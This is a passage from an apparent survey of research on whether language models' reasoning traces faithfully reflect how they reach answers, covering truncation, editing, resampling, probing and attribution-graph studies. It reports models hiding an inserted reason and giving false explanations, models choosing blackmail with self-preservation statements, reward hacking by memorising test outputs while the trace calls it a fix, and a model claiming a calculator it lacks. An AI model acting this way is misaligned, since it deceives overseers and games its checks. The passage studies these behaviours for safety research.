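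The filler test checks whether the model benefits only from having more tokens to compute with. The researchers replaced the trace with rows of dots of various lengths, and accuracy didn't rise on any benchmark. (The dots in Zaman and Srivastava's test served a different purpose, which was to show whether the model needed the text.)

Paraphrasing the trace tests whether its wording carries hidden information, such as a code in the punctuation that a human reader would miss. A model that couldn't see the question reworded the start of the trace, and the original model continued from there. Accuracy stayed about the same on almost every benchmark, so the traces' usefulness probably didn't depend on their exact wording.

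### The area over the curve

To summarise the truncation test, Lanham and colleagues plotted how often the model gave its final answer against how much of the trace it had seen. Suppose a model always answers 102 after its full three-step trace for 17 × 6. With no trace it answers 102 in 40% of attempts, after one step in 50%, and after two steps in 90%. If straight lines join these points, the area under the curve is

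(0.45 + 0.70 + 0.95) / 3 = 0.70

where each term is the average height over one step. The area over the curve is 1 − 0.70, or 0.30. A model that has stored 102 as a fact would answer 102 at every point, for an area of zero. A larger area therefore means that more of the trace was needed. The mistake test has a similar curve, based on where in the trace the mistake appears. For each benchmark, the researchers averaged the areas for traces of different lengths, giving more weight to common lengths.

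| Benchmark | Area, truncation | Area, mistakes | Accuracy gained from the trace (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.3 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| MMLU | 0.12 | 0.21 | 3.8 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 4.4 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 2.7 |
| ARC Challenge (science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 2.3 |
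| ARC Easy (science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8 |

The trace changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA and less than 10% of the time on the three science benchmarks. On LogiQA, traces often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one point, so they must have replaced right answers with wrong ones nearly as often as they corrected wrong ones.

On seven of the eight benchmarks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing a trace more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On addition problems, larger models also relied on the trace less, and models of any given size relied on it less for easier sums. Lanham and colleagues conclude that larger models produce less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks, and suggest choosing a smaller model where faithfulness matters.

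The measurement doesn't fully support that conclusion. A large model that can add two numbers in a single pass doesn't need written steps, but it might still use them when they are there. The table gives some evidence of this, since the area is larger for mistakes than for truncation on every benchmark, as we would expect if the model sometimes followed a faulty trace on questions it could have answered without one. Some of the difference may be due to chance, because the model rewrote the rest of the trace after each mistake and could have reached a different answer even without the mistake. The researchers acknowledge that they had no independent view of the model's reasoning to compare with their results.

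### When the answer settles

Since 2023, models have begun to get some benefit from filler without special training, whereas Pfau and colleagues had found a benefit only after such training. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on competition mathematics from 45% to 51% when the model had to answer without written reasoning. Lanham and colleagues' negative result therefore no longer holds for models in general. Traces have also grown from a few sentences to hundreds or thousands of tokens, so it makes more sense to ask where in a trace the answer stops changing.

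Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, located that point by extending the truncation test. After each sentence, they inserted the marker that ends the model's reasoning, added the opening words of an answer, and recorded what the model answered. This gives a series A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ, where A₀ is the answer with no trace. The last switch is

t* = the largest i for which Aᵢ ≠ Aᵢ₊₁

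In the missing-file question, suppose the series is Ben, Ben, Carla, Carla, Carla, Carla. The last switch is between A₁ and A₂, so the answer settles after the second of the five sentences. Answers often changed for a sentence or two and then changed back, so the researchers also computed a smoothed series, in which a new answer counts only once it has lasted for several sentences.

With the small model Qwen3-4B, the answer changed on only 32% of questions. When it did, the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. The smoothed results differ greatly between tasks.

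| Task | Answer never changed (%) | Tokens after the last switch | Share of the trace (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 67.0 | 867 | 43.1 |
| Mathematics with numeric answers | 23.5 | 1,193 | 51.8 |
| Writing a search query | 63.0 | 107 | 44.7 |
| Choosing a software tool | 98.8 | 856 | 56.6 |

The 32% average is low largely because the model almost never changed its choice on the tool-selection task. On the mathematics problems, its answer changed about three-quarters of the time. The token counts seem to cover only traces with at least one switch, since a trace whose answer never changed would count in full. If so, the tool-selection figure comes from only about 12 of 1,000 traces.

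The gap also appeared on harder tests, including the 2026 AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. On these tests, 32% to 67% of the tokens came after the last switch.

Much of this text is evidently dispensable. Datta and colleagues trained a probe to predict when the answer had settled, and stopping Qwen3-4B at that point saved about 500 tokens per question and reduced accuracy by less than 2%. But the remaining text may do more than "explain later". For multiple-choice questions, the researchers recorded only the most probable option. If the probability of Carla rises from 0.40 to 0.95 over a trace and no other option overtakes it, the method records no change, even though the trace has turned a guess into a confident answer. The later text may also contain checks, which leave the recorded option unchanged when they confirm the answer but could have changed it if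 they had found an error. The last switch can be identified only in hindsight.

### Inserting a reason and asking about it

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, added text to the trace instead of truncating it, and then asked the model to explain its answer. They wrote 50 requests for lists in which models almost always include a particular item, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century.

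The researchers then inserted into the trace a first-person instruction to leave that item out. The reason included was hatred of humans in the extreme version and something milder in the plausible version, such as that pseudoscientific groups have misused Einstein's name. The model continued the trace from there and wrote its list. The researchers then asked why the item was missing, and an LLM judge decided whether the model gave the inserted reason as its own. The judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 93.6% of a sample of 500 replies.

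| Model | Item still listed, extreme (%) | Item still listed, plausible (%) | Reason disclosed, extreme (%) | Reason disclosed, plausible (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4 | 43.6 | 5.1 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1 | 7.1 | 17.9 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8 | 13.9 | 1.0 | 14.2 |

Without the inserted text, every model listed the item more than 99% of the time, so the text in the trace strongly affected the answer. Yet when asked why they had left the item out, the models seldom gave the inserted reason, especially the extreme one. They gave other explanations, for example that the list favoured a diversity of fields. Such an explanation can't account for leaving out Einstein, because the same model nearly always includes him when its trace is unedited.

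A trace can therefore have an important effect on the answer even when the model's later account of the trace is false. Editing the trace will reveal more about why a model gave an answer than asking the model will, much as Nisbett and Wilson's experiments revealed influences that their participants couldn't report.

The disclosure rates are less certain. One passage in the paper limits the follow-up question to answers that had changed, but another applies it to all 30,000 edited traces. If the question covered all of them, the models sometimes had no omission to explain. Among real omissions, DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate could then be as high as 63% for plausible reasons, but it would still be only about 7% for extreme ones.

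The prompts may also have encouraged concealment. In the conversations that the paper prints in full, the system prompt said that the model's reasoning was private and that users couldn't see it without permission. A reply quoted from the main experiment also mentions a private "think" section, so the same instruction may have applied there. The full conversations rule out one innocent explanation, that the model could no longer see its earlier trace. In one of them, DeepSeek-R1 referred in its new trace to its earlier decision and wrote, "I can't reveal that irrational bias."

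It is also unclear whether the inserted reason had any effect of its own. Each insertion combined a reason with an instruction to omit the item, and for Qwen3-235B, a reason expressing hatred of humans worked about as well as a mild objection. The model may have just followed the instruction. If so, it could accurately explain that it left Einstein out because its reasoning contained an instruction to do so, but the judge might not have counted that as disclosure under its strict definition.

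### Routes around the trace

These tests all look for a difference between an answer that depends on the trace and one that bypasses it. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, turn this difference into a general definition. Let P be the prompt, C the trace and A the answer. In a faithful response, the information that determines the answer travels from P to C to A. In an unfaithful one, some of it goes straight from P to A. The definition has three requirements:

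- **Sufficiency:** the trace is enough to predict the answer, so the uncertainty H(A | C) is low.
- **Completeness:** once the trace is known, the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer, so I(P; A | C) is close to zero.
- **Necessity:** changing the trace changes the answer.

A trace that ends "so it must be Carla" is sufficient, because a reader can predict the answer from the trace alone. It is still unnecessary if the model would have chosen Carla without it. It is incomplete if it omits a professor's hint that also influenced the answer.

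To measure sufficiency, Jia and colleagues use a separate model's uncertainty about the answer when it sees only the trace. For necessity, they tried two measures. One blocks the answer from attending to the trace and computes how far the answer's probabilities move:

D(p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. If the model gives Carla 0.9 and Ben 0.1 with the trace, and 0.5 each without it, the divergence is about 0.37. The other measure uses gradients, which measure how much a tiny change in each token's vector would affect the answer. If the gradients add up to 2 over the prompt, 6 over the trace and 2 over the answer, the trace's share is 0.6. The prompt's share, 0.2, serves as a measure of how much influence bypasses the trace.

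The researchers checked these measures on two models that had changed their answers after a hint. According to a panel of LLM judges, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The uncertainty and gradient measures also ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful, but the divergence measure reversed the order. With only two models, any measure has a 50% chance of ranking them correctly by luck. The divergence measure's failure is more informative, because it blocks the whole trace, which is much like truncating the trace to nothing. A model can acknowledge a hint and still not need its trace, since the hint already supplies the answer.

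Completeness is also hard to measure. If a trace ends with "Carla", the model still has to use the prompt to match Carla to option C. This direct route from prompt to answer isn't a shortcut. The gradient measure can also favour long traces, because it adds up the gradients over all their tokens.

Jia and colleagues then used the same idea in reinforcement learning. They changed how each update adjusted the weights and left the reward as it was, without adding one for faithful traces. One method stops answer tokens from attending to the prompt during the update. Another, CoT Gradient, lets only the positions in the trace contribute directly to changes in the weights.

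In one experiment, a 1-billion-parameter model did arithmetic with a hint that was right 75% of the time. After ordinary training, it followed the hint but seldom mentioned it. All four new methods made it mention the hint more often, and CoT Gradient also made it more accurate when the hint was wrong. The researchers then altered the hint's value in either the prompt or the trace. With ordinary training, the answer depended more and more on the value in the prompt. With CoT Gradient, it depended on the value in the trace at least about as much as on the value in the prompt. These results are better evidence than the mentions because they show a change in what affects the answer.

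In another experiment, models had to repair faulty programs and earned a reward for passing tests they could see. They learned to cheat by writing a table of the expected outputs. After ordinary training, the table almost never appeared in the trace. Three of the four new methods made it appear much more often, but the models still cheated.

The training had moved the cheating into the trace, which would help anyone monitoring the model, but the traces didn't describe it honestly. In the paper's printed example, the trace from CoT Gradient calls the table of memorised outputs "a corrected version" of the program.

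The benefit carried over to an unfamiliar situation. A 7-billion-parameter model was trained on mathematics without hints, then tested with wrong hints. It followed them about as often after CoT Gradient as after ordinary training, but when it followed one, the hint appeared in its trace far more often after CoT Gradient. Its accuracy without hints was no worse.

### Edits that the model notices

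The main weakness of editing a trace is that when the answer stays the same, we can't tell whether the model ignored the inserted error or corrected it. Lanham and colleagues' mistake test has this problem because the model could write more steps after the edit.

Models trained to reason are good at finding such errors. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) edited the traces of nine open models at five points, using seven kinds of edit, including a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia and a paraphrase of everything so far. They sampled eight continuations from each edited trace and counted the model as robust if at least five reached the right answer. Most models scored nearly perfectly on most edits. After the researchers inserted five wrong steps one after another, the two strongest models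 were still right more than 99% of the time.

The researchers used only problems that every model had already solved, which makes recovery easier. Even so, the traces show that the models responded to the edits. After a false claim about multiplying by nine, one model wrote, "Wait, no, that's not quite right", and returned to the equation in the problem. In unedited traces, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt. The rate jumped after most edits and returned to normal within about five sentences.

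Models also wrote more when they repaired a trace. After a wrong step, most models' traces were 8% to 32% longer than the originals, and a Wikipedia paragraph often more than doubled the length. If a model ignored its trace, these edits should not make it write more. Researchers who use the mistake test on a reasoning model should therefore check what it writes after the edit as well as its answer, because a model that uses its trace carefully could still have a low area over the curve when only answers are measured.

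Paraphrasing also needs a new interpretation. In Lanham and colleagues' test, a fall in accuracy would have suggested that the wording contained hidden information. Von Recum and colleagues found that paraphrasing lowered accuracy more consistently than any other edit, but the models may have lost accuracy simply because they checked less. The paraphrases had removed expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style. They expressed doubt about half as often as normal, and most wrote much shorter traces.

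Unnatural text can still change the answer. Hao and colleagues inserted text that no model would normally write, such as that it must leave out Einstein because it hates humans, and the insertions had large effects. One difference is that a model can detect a false claim about arithmetic because it conflicts with the problem, whereas a list of great scientists has no right answer to check against. The effect of an edit therefore depends on both how much the model uses its trace and whether it can detect that something is wrong.

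A more natural method is to replace a step with another that the model might have written at that point. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) compared handwritten sentences with sentences resampled from the model, using models that were deciding whether to commit blackmail. The resampled sentences affected the decision much more than the handwritten ones, which barely changed it.

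## Resampling from each step to find the steps that matter

A researcher can stop a trace just before one of its sentences and let the model write a replacement, instead of supplying one from outside. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) used this method to measure how much each sentence matters.

### Plans and calculations

The researchers chose ten difficult problems from MATH that the model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one trace that ended in the right answer and one that ended in a wrong answer. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences.

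For each sentence S, they sampled 100 rollouts that kept S and 100 that started just before it, so that the model wrote a replacement, T. The model often writes much the same sentence again, and such a rollout reveals little about what S contributed. The researchers therefore used a second model to compare the meanings of S and T, and kept only the rollouts in which they differed. The importance of S is

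D(answers when T differs from S ‖ answers when S is kept)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Jia and colleagues also used. Suppose 80% of rollouts answer 19 and 20% answer 20 when the sentence is there, but only 40% answer 19 and 60% answer 20 when the model writes something different. The importance is 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2), or about 0.38.

One problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that each of the five digits takes four bits, which makes 20. But the leading 6 is 110 in binary and takes only three bits, so the right answer is 19. As the model continues with the wrong approach, fewer and fewer rollouts end in 19. In the 13th sentence it starts converting the number to decimal instead, and the share of right answers jumps. A truncation test would miss this jump because the model hasn't done the calculation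 at that point, so it can't yet give the right answer if forced to stop.

The two methods also rank kinds of sentence differently. When Bogdan and colleagues made the model answer immediately after each sentence, calculations had the largest effect. When they resampled, plans and expressions of uncertainty, including backtracking, had larger effects than calculations and recalled facts. Calculations probably had less effect here because once the model has written a plan to convert the number to decimal, it will almost always do so. Self-checks also had fairly small effects. The ranking was similar for a smaller model based on Llama on the same problems.

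Two tests of the model's internals partly support this ranking. In the first, some attention heads, the units that carry out attention within a layer, concentrated on a few earlier sentences. Plans and expressions of uncertainty received much of this attention, but so did self-checks. In the second, the researchers blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured how the probabilities of later tokens changed. The results correlated weakly with those from resampling (0.20 on average, and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart).

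Ten problems are too few to settle how sentence types rank in general. The researchers also had to pick problems on which the model's answers varied, because resampling can't show which steps matter if every rollout reaches the same answer. The scores for calculations are less certain than those for plans, because the model more often rewrites a calculation in the same form, which leaves fewer rollouts to compare.

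### Ideas that come back

A model that drops an idea at one point may still write it a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *Thought Anchors*, therefore resampled again whenever a similar sentence reappeared. They call the number of attempts needed to get rid of an idea its resilience. They measured importance using only the rollouts in which the idea never returned.

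They applied this to traces from four models in a scenario where the model can threaten to reveal a man's affair. Some traces include statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." These were the easiest kind to eliminate, taking about one to four attempts. Removing them hardly changed how often the model chose blackmail, with a divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. The original measure from *Thought Anchors* had rated all the categories about equally, so the difference appeared only when the researchers stopped ideas from returning.

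Macar and colleagues infer that the statements about survival are closer to post-hoc rationalisations than to causes. That conclusion is reasonable for the sentences themselves, but weaker for the motive behind them. A tendency towards self-preservation could influence which plan the model writes even if the model never mentions survival, and deleting the sentences wouldn't remove that tendency.

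### A step's advantage

Divergence measures how much the answers change but not in which direction. It also rises when probability moves between two answers that are both beside the point. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* instead uses a quantity from reinforcement learning called the advantage:

advantage of a step = value of the prefix after the step − value of the prefix before it

The value here is usually the share of rollouts that reach the trace's own final answer, right or wrong, whereas rollout labels for training use the correct answer. In the faulty multiplication, the step "7 × 6 = 48" lowered the value for the correct answer, 102, from 0.8 to 0.3. If the trace ended in 108, and so did every rollout that didn't reach 102, the step raised the value for 108 from 0.2 to 0.7, an advantage of 0.5.

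The paper compares two self-checks from one trace on a competition geometry problem. In the first, the model wrote that "maybe I made an error in the problem setup" and that it would check again. This step had no effect on the chance of reaching the final answer. Later it wrote, "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A." This led it to find a sign error, and the chance rose from about 52% to about 94%. An annotator would give both steps the same skill label. The second is more specific, so a careful reader might suspect that it matters more, but they couldn't tell from the text alone that the mistake was in point A.

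The researchers measured advantage in traces from three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each model wrote ten responses to each of 180 maths problems, with its long-reasoning "thinking" mode switched off. The smallest model also answered some of the problems with thinking on. The researchers treated each paragraph as a step and sampled 50 rollouts from every step.

Fifty rollouts give only a rough estimate. When the true value is 0.5, the standard error is about 0.07, and the difference between two neighbouring estimates has a standard error of 0.10. In a trace with hundreds of steps, many apparent jumps would be noise. A single comparison would need about 392 rollouts per prefix to detect a jump of 0.1 reliably.

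The researchers got round this by looking for lasting jumps in the value. Their method divides the trace into stretches where the value seems constant and pools the rollouts in each stretch. A stretch of 25 steps has 1,250 rollouts, which reduces the standard error to about 0.014. They called a step consequential if the value changed there by more than 0.1 with at least 95% probability, and if the change could be traced to that one step. To check the method, they split the rollouts in half. Steps the method picked in one half passed again in the other half 97% to 99% of the time, compared with 10% to 36% for steps picked by comparing each pair of neighbouring steps.

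Only about 1.8% of the smallest model's steps were consequential with thinking off, and about 0.5% with thinking on. These counts are strict because the method discards jumps that it can't assign to a single step. But in simulations where the value rose steadily over five steps, the method usually attributed the whole rise to one of them. The researchers estimate that up to 13% of traces contain a gradual rise like this.

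Whether answers form suddenly or gradually may depend on how they are measured. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) tracked the answer's probability at the end of each step and found that it often jumps to a high, stable level in a single step, well before the trace ends. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, by contrast, the thinking model approached its wrong answers gradually 59% of the time and suddenly 24% of the time. The base-16 problem suggests how both could be true. A plan can make the right answer more likely in rollouts long before the model could state it, while the probability of giving that answer immediately would jump only when the calculation was finished.

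### Needed steps with no advantage

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* points out that a step can be logically necessary and still have zero advantage, so the other 98% of steps may still contribute to the answer. Suppose a strong model evaluates a long expression made of "and", "or" and "not" one part at a time, and always gets the right answer. Each result may be essential to the next step, but the value is 1 throughout, because from any point the model reliably writes whatever is still missing.

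The paper derives the size of this effect. Let π be the probability that the model writes a given step, Q the value after that step, and Q′ the average value after any other step the model might have written. The value beforehand is πQ + (1 − π)Q′, so

advantage = (1 − π)(Q − Q′)

Suppose the model writes the step 90% of the time. It always succeeds when it does, and succeeds half the time when it writes something else. The advantage is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, too small to count as consequential, although the step doubles the chance of success. *Thought Anchors* tries to measure the difference between Q and Q′ more directly by discarding rollouts in which the replacement is similar to the original step. But if the model writes the step 99% of the time, only about one rollout in 100 remains for measuring Q′.

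The same point undermines a conclusion in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*. The share of responses whose value for the right answer was high from start to finish rose from 24% to 61% when thinking was turned on. The paper takes this to mean that the model had effectively solved those problems before it began to respond. But every rollout includes fresh reasoning, so a model that reliably works out the answer in writing would have a high value at the first step even if it couldn't answer at all without the trace. To separate the two cases, researchers would have to make the model answer immediately, as Lanham and colleagues did.

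Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, measured the effect of a step without depending on how often the model would write it. They slightly changed the numbers in the step and recorded how much the probability of the final answer moved when the model had to answer at once. They did this twice, first with the earlier steps intact and then with the numbers in those steps changed too. The score is the average of the two effects, ignoring their signs:

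score = (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered|) / 2

The second condition detects steps that the model can use but hardly needs, because they repeat information available elsewhere. If changing a self-check lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.94 when the earlier steps are intact, but from 0.40 to 0.10 when they are not, the score is (0.01 + 0.30) / 2, or 0.155.

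Many steps had almost no effect in either condition. On MATH problems, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a large open model, scored 0.005 or less, as did nearly 60% of those written by Qwen3.6-35B. Some were self-checks that contained the correct figure, yet the model still gave a wrong answer when the researchers altered the earlier numbers. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps from another large model's traces preserved most of its accuracy. Like any measure that relies on forced answers, the score would probably miss a plan like the 13th sentence of the base-16 trace, which mattered because of what the model went on to write.

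### A hint that settles the answer in advance

The standard hint test checks whether a trace mentions a hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* instead tests whether any step still makes a difference once the hint is there. The researchers took 100 personal stories from people who had asked online whether they had behaved badly, choosing ones where readers had clearly agreed that the writer was in the wrong. They gave the smallest Qwen3 model, with thinking on, each story either unchanged or with a note that an expert thought the writer was not in the wrong.

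Adding the note raised the share of stories on which the model sided with the author from 37% to 95%, and lowered the share of responses with at least one consequential step from 58% to 15%. In one typical case, nearly every rollout from the first step onwards gave the expert's answer, even though the model went on to weigh both sides at length. The drop in consequential steps also appeared in the 37 stories where the model had sided with the author without the note, so it wasn't limited to cases where the note changed the answer.

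A trace could therefore pass the usual hint test by mentioning the expert and still contain no step that changed the outcome. The model may still have relied on the arguments in the trace. Every rollout had the note in its prompt, and if the note leads the model to write arguments for the author every time, those arguments will have no advantage, however much the model relies on them.

Macar and colleagues tested how the reasoning text affects the model's answer when the hint is removed. They collected 40 traces in which a 14-billion-parameter model had followed a professor's wrong hint without mentioning it. They copied the first sentence of each trace into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 rollouts, then did the same with the first two sentences, and so on. The share of rollouts giving the hinted answer usually rose gradually as they added sentences, with no single sentence responsible.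 This was partly because the model wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had a hint, so it had fewer occasions to reconsider.

When the prompt contains a hint, the steps may have no advantage because the outcome is already close to certain. But the same kind of text can push a model without the hint towards the hinted answer. The two experiments used different models and questions, so it would be worth running both tests on the same traces.

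### Whether a reader can pick out the important steps

Measuring advantage takes thousands of rollouts for a single long trace. Having a language model read the trace and point out the steps that mattered would take much less compute. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* tested this with four Qwen models as judges. Each judge saw the question, the correct answer and the whole response, and estimated the advantage of one step at a time.

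Consequential steps are so rare that a judge could flag no steps and still be right 98% of the time. The researchers therefore used PR-AUC, the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged steps that are consequential, and recall is the share of consequential steps that the judge flags. The curve shows how precision changes as the judge flags more steps, starting with those it rates highest. Suppose two of ten steps are consequential, and a judge ranks them first and fourth. Precision is 1/1 at the first consequential step and 2/4 at the second, and the area is roughly their average, 0.75. A random ranking scores about the same as the share of steps that are consequential, which is 0.018 here.

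Even a perfect judge couldn't score 1, because the labels come from a limited number of rollouts and contain some errors. The researchers estimated the highest score to expect by using half of the rollouts to predict the labels from the other half. This noise ceiling was about 0.6. The best judge without special training, a 27-billion-parameter model, scored one-ninth of that.

The researchers then trained critics, models that learn from rollout results to predict the value at each step. The critics scored 0.28 to 0.30, about half the ceiling, on responses with wrong final answers, but only 0.065 to 0.10 on responses with right ones. Larger critics did no better than small ones overall, so weak reading ability is probably not the main problem.

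The critics may have done better on wrong responses partly because the consequential step in those is often the one that states the answer, which a critic can learn to recognise without following the argument. They had few clues in right responses, which include the moments when a model discovers how to solve a problem.

The text might also not be enough to judge a step because the step's advantage depends on what the model would have done otherwise, and a single trace contains only what it did. The second self-check in the geometry problem was valuable because about half of the model's other attempts from that point would have ended differently, and a reader can't see those attempts. The low scores therefore show that a trace is a poor guide to which steps were decisive, but not that any of the steps are false.

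The model's activations may hold more information about which steps matter than its text does. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues, 2026) defined a step as important if the model could no longer reach the right answer without it. Given equal numbers of important and removable steps, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the important ones with at most 60% accuracy, while probes trained on the activations reached at least 80%. Gemini's rankings were also less useful than random ones for reducing a trace to a minimal set of steps. The comparison with Gemini somewhat favours the probes, because the researchers used signals from inside the model to choose the labels. They recognised the risk of circularity and also ran the test with other labels.

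### What people see in a trace

People also do poorly on a related task. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) asked 80 people which earlier sentence in a trace had influenced a later one. The traces were DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B's reasoning on grade-school maths problems. To find the correct answers, the researchers deleted one earlier sentence at a time, kept everything else, and had the model write the later sentence again, always choosing the most probable token. If the new sentence meant something quite different from the original, they counted the deleted sentence as an influence.

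Each of the 50 questions offered four earlier sentences, only one of which had influenced the target. Participants also saw how the target would have begun without the sentence that influenced it. They were right 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. The most popular choice was right on only about 40% of the questions. Education, experience with AI and time spent on a question made no significant difference.

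In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The earlier sentence that most affects the target is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model moves on to what it should work out first. The earlier sentence that gives the length of each sprint may seem the obvious choice, but it matters less because the model can still find the length in the question.

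This example also shows how narrow the test is. Deleting the "Hmm" sentence changes what the model writes next, but there is no reason to think it would change the answer, 540 metres. Participants probably looked for the source of the information, but they were scored on predicting what would change the text that followed. The average also hides a large difference between the two models. People scored 37.8% on traces from DeepSeek-R1, well above chance, but 20.9% on those from Qwen3-32B, which is below chance. The below-chance score suggests that readers were applying a consistent rule that was wrong for that model. The study is good evidence that a sentence's apparent role can differ from its effect on the next few words. It is weaker evidence about whether people could find the decisive step in a harder problem, though the failure of the language-model judges gives little reason for optimism.

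### The trace as stored state

Most of the same team offer a way to think about such results in *State over Tokens*. Levy and colleagues argue that a trace is best understood as a computation's stored state, the information a process saves so that it can continue, rather than as an explanation. They illustrate this with the examples of the whiteboard and the disguised Catalan numbers.

An explanation describes work already done, while a state needs to contain only what the next cycle will use, and many different computations could have produced the same state. A program that computes the Catalan numbers in order uses 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 to get 42, but those five numbers don't explain how it got there because they don't include the formula. Another program might compute two numbers per cycle and save only the second, leaving only 1, 5 and 42. A reader couldn't tell from that list which numbers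 the program had computed but not saved.

On this view, people who read a trace as an explanation wrongly assume that it is complete and that the model uses words in their ordinary sense. The "Hmm" sentence fits the second mistake, since it contains no information about sprints but still influences what the model writes next.

The evidence for the first point is much stronger than for the second. Hint tests have repeatedly found influences that traces leave out. But when the model in the base-16 problem wrote that it would convert the number to decimal, it did so, and the plan had the effect an English reader would expect. Lanham and colleagues' paraphrasing test also gave no sign of a private code. Levy and colleagues, like Korbak and colleagues, suggest that training on human text may lead models to use words in their ordinary sense, though they leave the question open. Their flat statement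 that traces "are not a faithful explanation" is therefore stronger than their argument requires.

Levy and colleagues also see a conflict in trying to make traces more faithful. The same tokens would have to store what the model will use next and describe what it has just done, and the best text for one purpose may be poor for the other. A note such as "x = 3" is enough to continue a calculation, but an account of how the model found x would take more tokens and might not help it continue. They would rather researchers worked out what each part of a trace stores and how the model uses it, and they cite *Thought Anchors* as a starting point.

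## Comparing the trace with the model's internal states

Rollouts show how a step changes what a model goes on to write, but not what the model computes internally. Researchers with access to the model's activations can search them for the calculation that a trace describes, or for an answer that the model hasn't written yet.

### Three calculations in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) compares in detail three traces from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, with the model's internal states. It uses attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the intermediate steps that lead a model from one prompt to its next token.

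A diagram of the model's neurons would be unreadable, because most neurons do several unrelated jobs. The researchers therefore trained a replacement made up of 30 million "features". Few features are active at once, and many respond to a recognisable idea, such as Texas. This let the researchers calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the next token. They graphed these contributions, dropping the weak connections and grouping related features by hand. The replacement doesn't reproduce the model exactly, so each graph also contains error nodes, which mark the gaps but have no known meaning.

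For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph leads from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin. The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers also tested Claude itself. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, Claude answered Sacramento.

One of the three traces involves the square root of 0.64. The graph shows that Claude takes the square root of 64, so the trace matches the computation.

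Another example involves the cosine of 23,423, which Claude can't work out directly. It writes that it is using a calculator, although it doesn't have one. The graph shows no sign of a calculation, so Claude was probably guessing, but the graph is incomplete and a calculation could be missing from it.

In the remaining trace, Claude needs to find the same cosine and multiply it by 5. This time the user claims to have worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. In the graph, the user's 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5 lead to 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, which Claude then writes as the value of the cosine.

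Checking the number wouldn't have exposed this, because the cosine is about 0.76 with the angle in radians, and 0.8 could pass for a rounded result. The interventions are more convincing. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for division by 5 moved Claude away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, Claude's trace ended at the new suggestion each time. In the square-root problem, changing the suggestion caused some second-guessing, but Claude still got the right answer.

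A hint test can show that a trace left out an influence. These experiments also show that the influence worked by setting an intermediate result that the trace presents as calculated.

These three traces don't show how often this happens. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were successes. They also had a good idea of what they would find in these three traces. Because the method takes the model's attention patterns as given, it can't explain why Claude attended to the user's answer.

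### When the answer becomes readable

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked a narrower question that they could test on hundreds of traces. They wanted to know how early the hidden states reveal the final answer and how far behind the text is. They studied DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. The models answered four-option questions from a cleaned-up version of MMLU, which mostly requires recall, and from GPQA, which requires several steps of scientific reasoning.

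At many points in each trace, the researchers predicted the model's final choice in three ways:

- A probe predicted it from the hidden states so far.
- They stopped the trace and made the model answer at once, much as Lanham and colleagues did.
- Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and reported which option it had settled on, or "N/A" if it hadn't settled on one.

An ordinary probe, which reads one token's hidden state, did little better than chance. No single token reliably carries the answer in a long trace. The researchers therefore used an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token:

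pooled state = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₜhₜ

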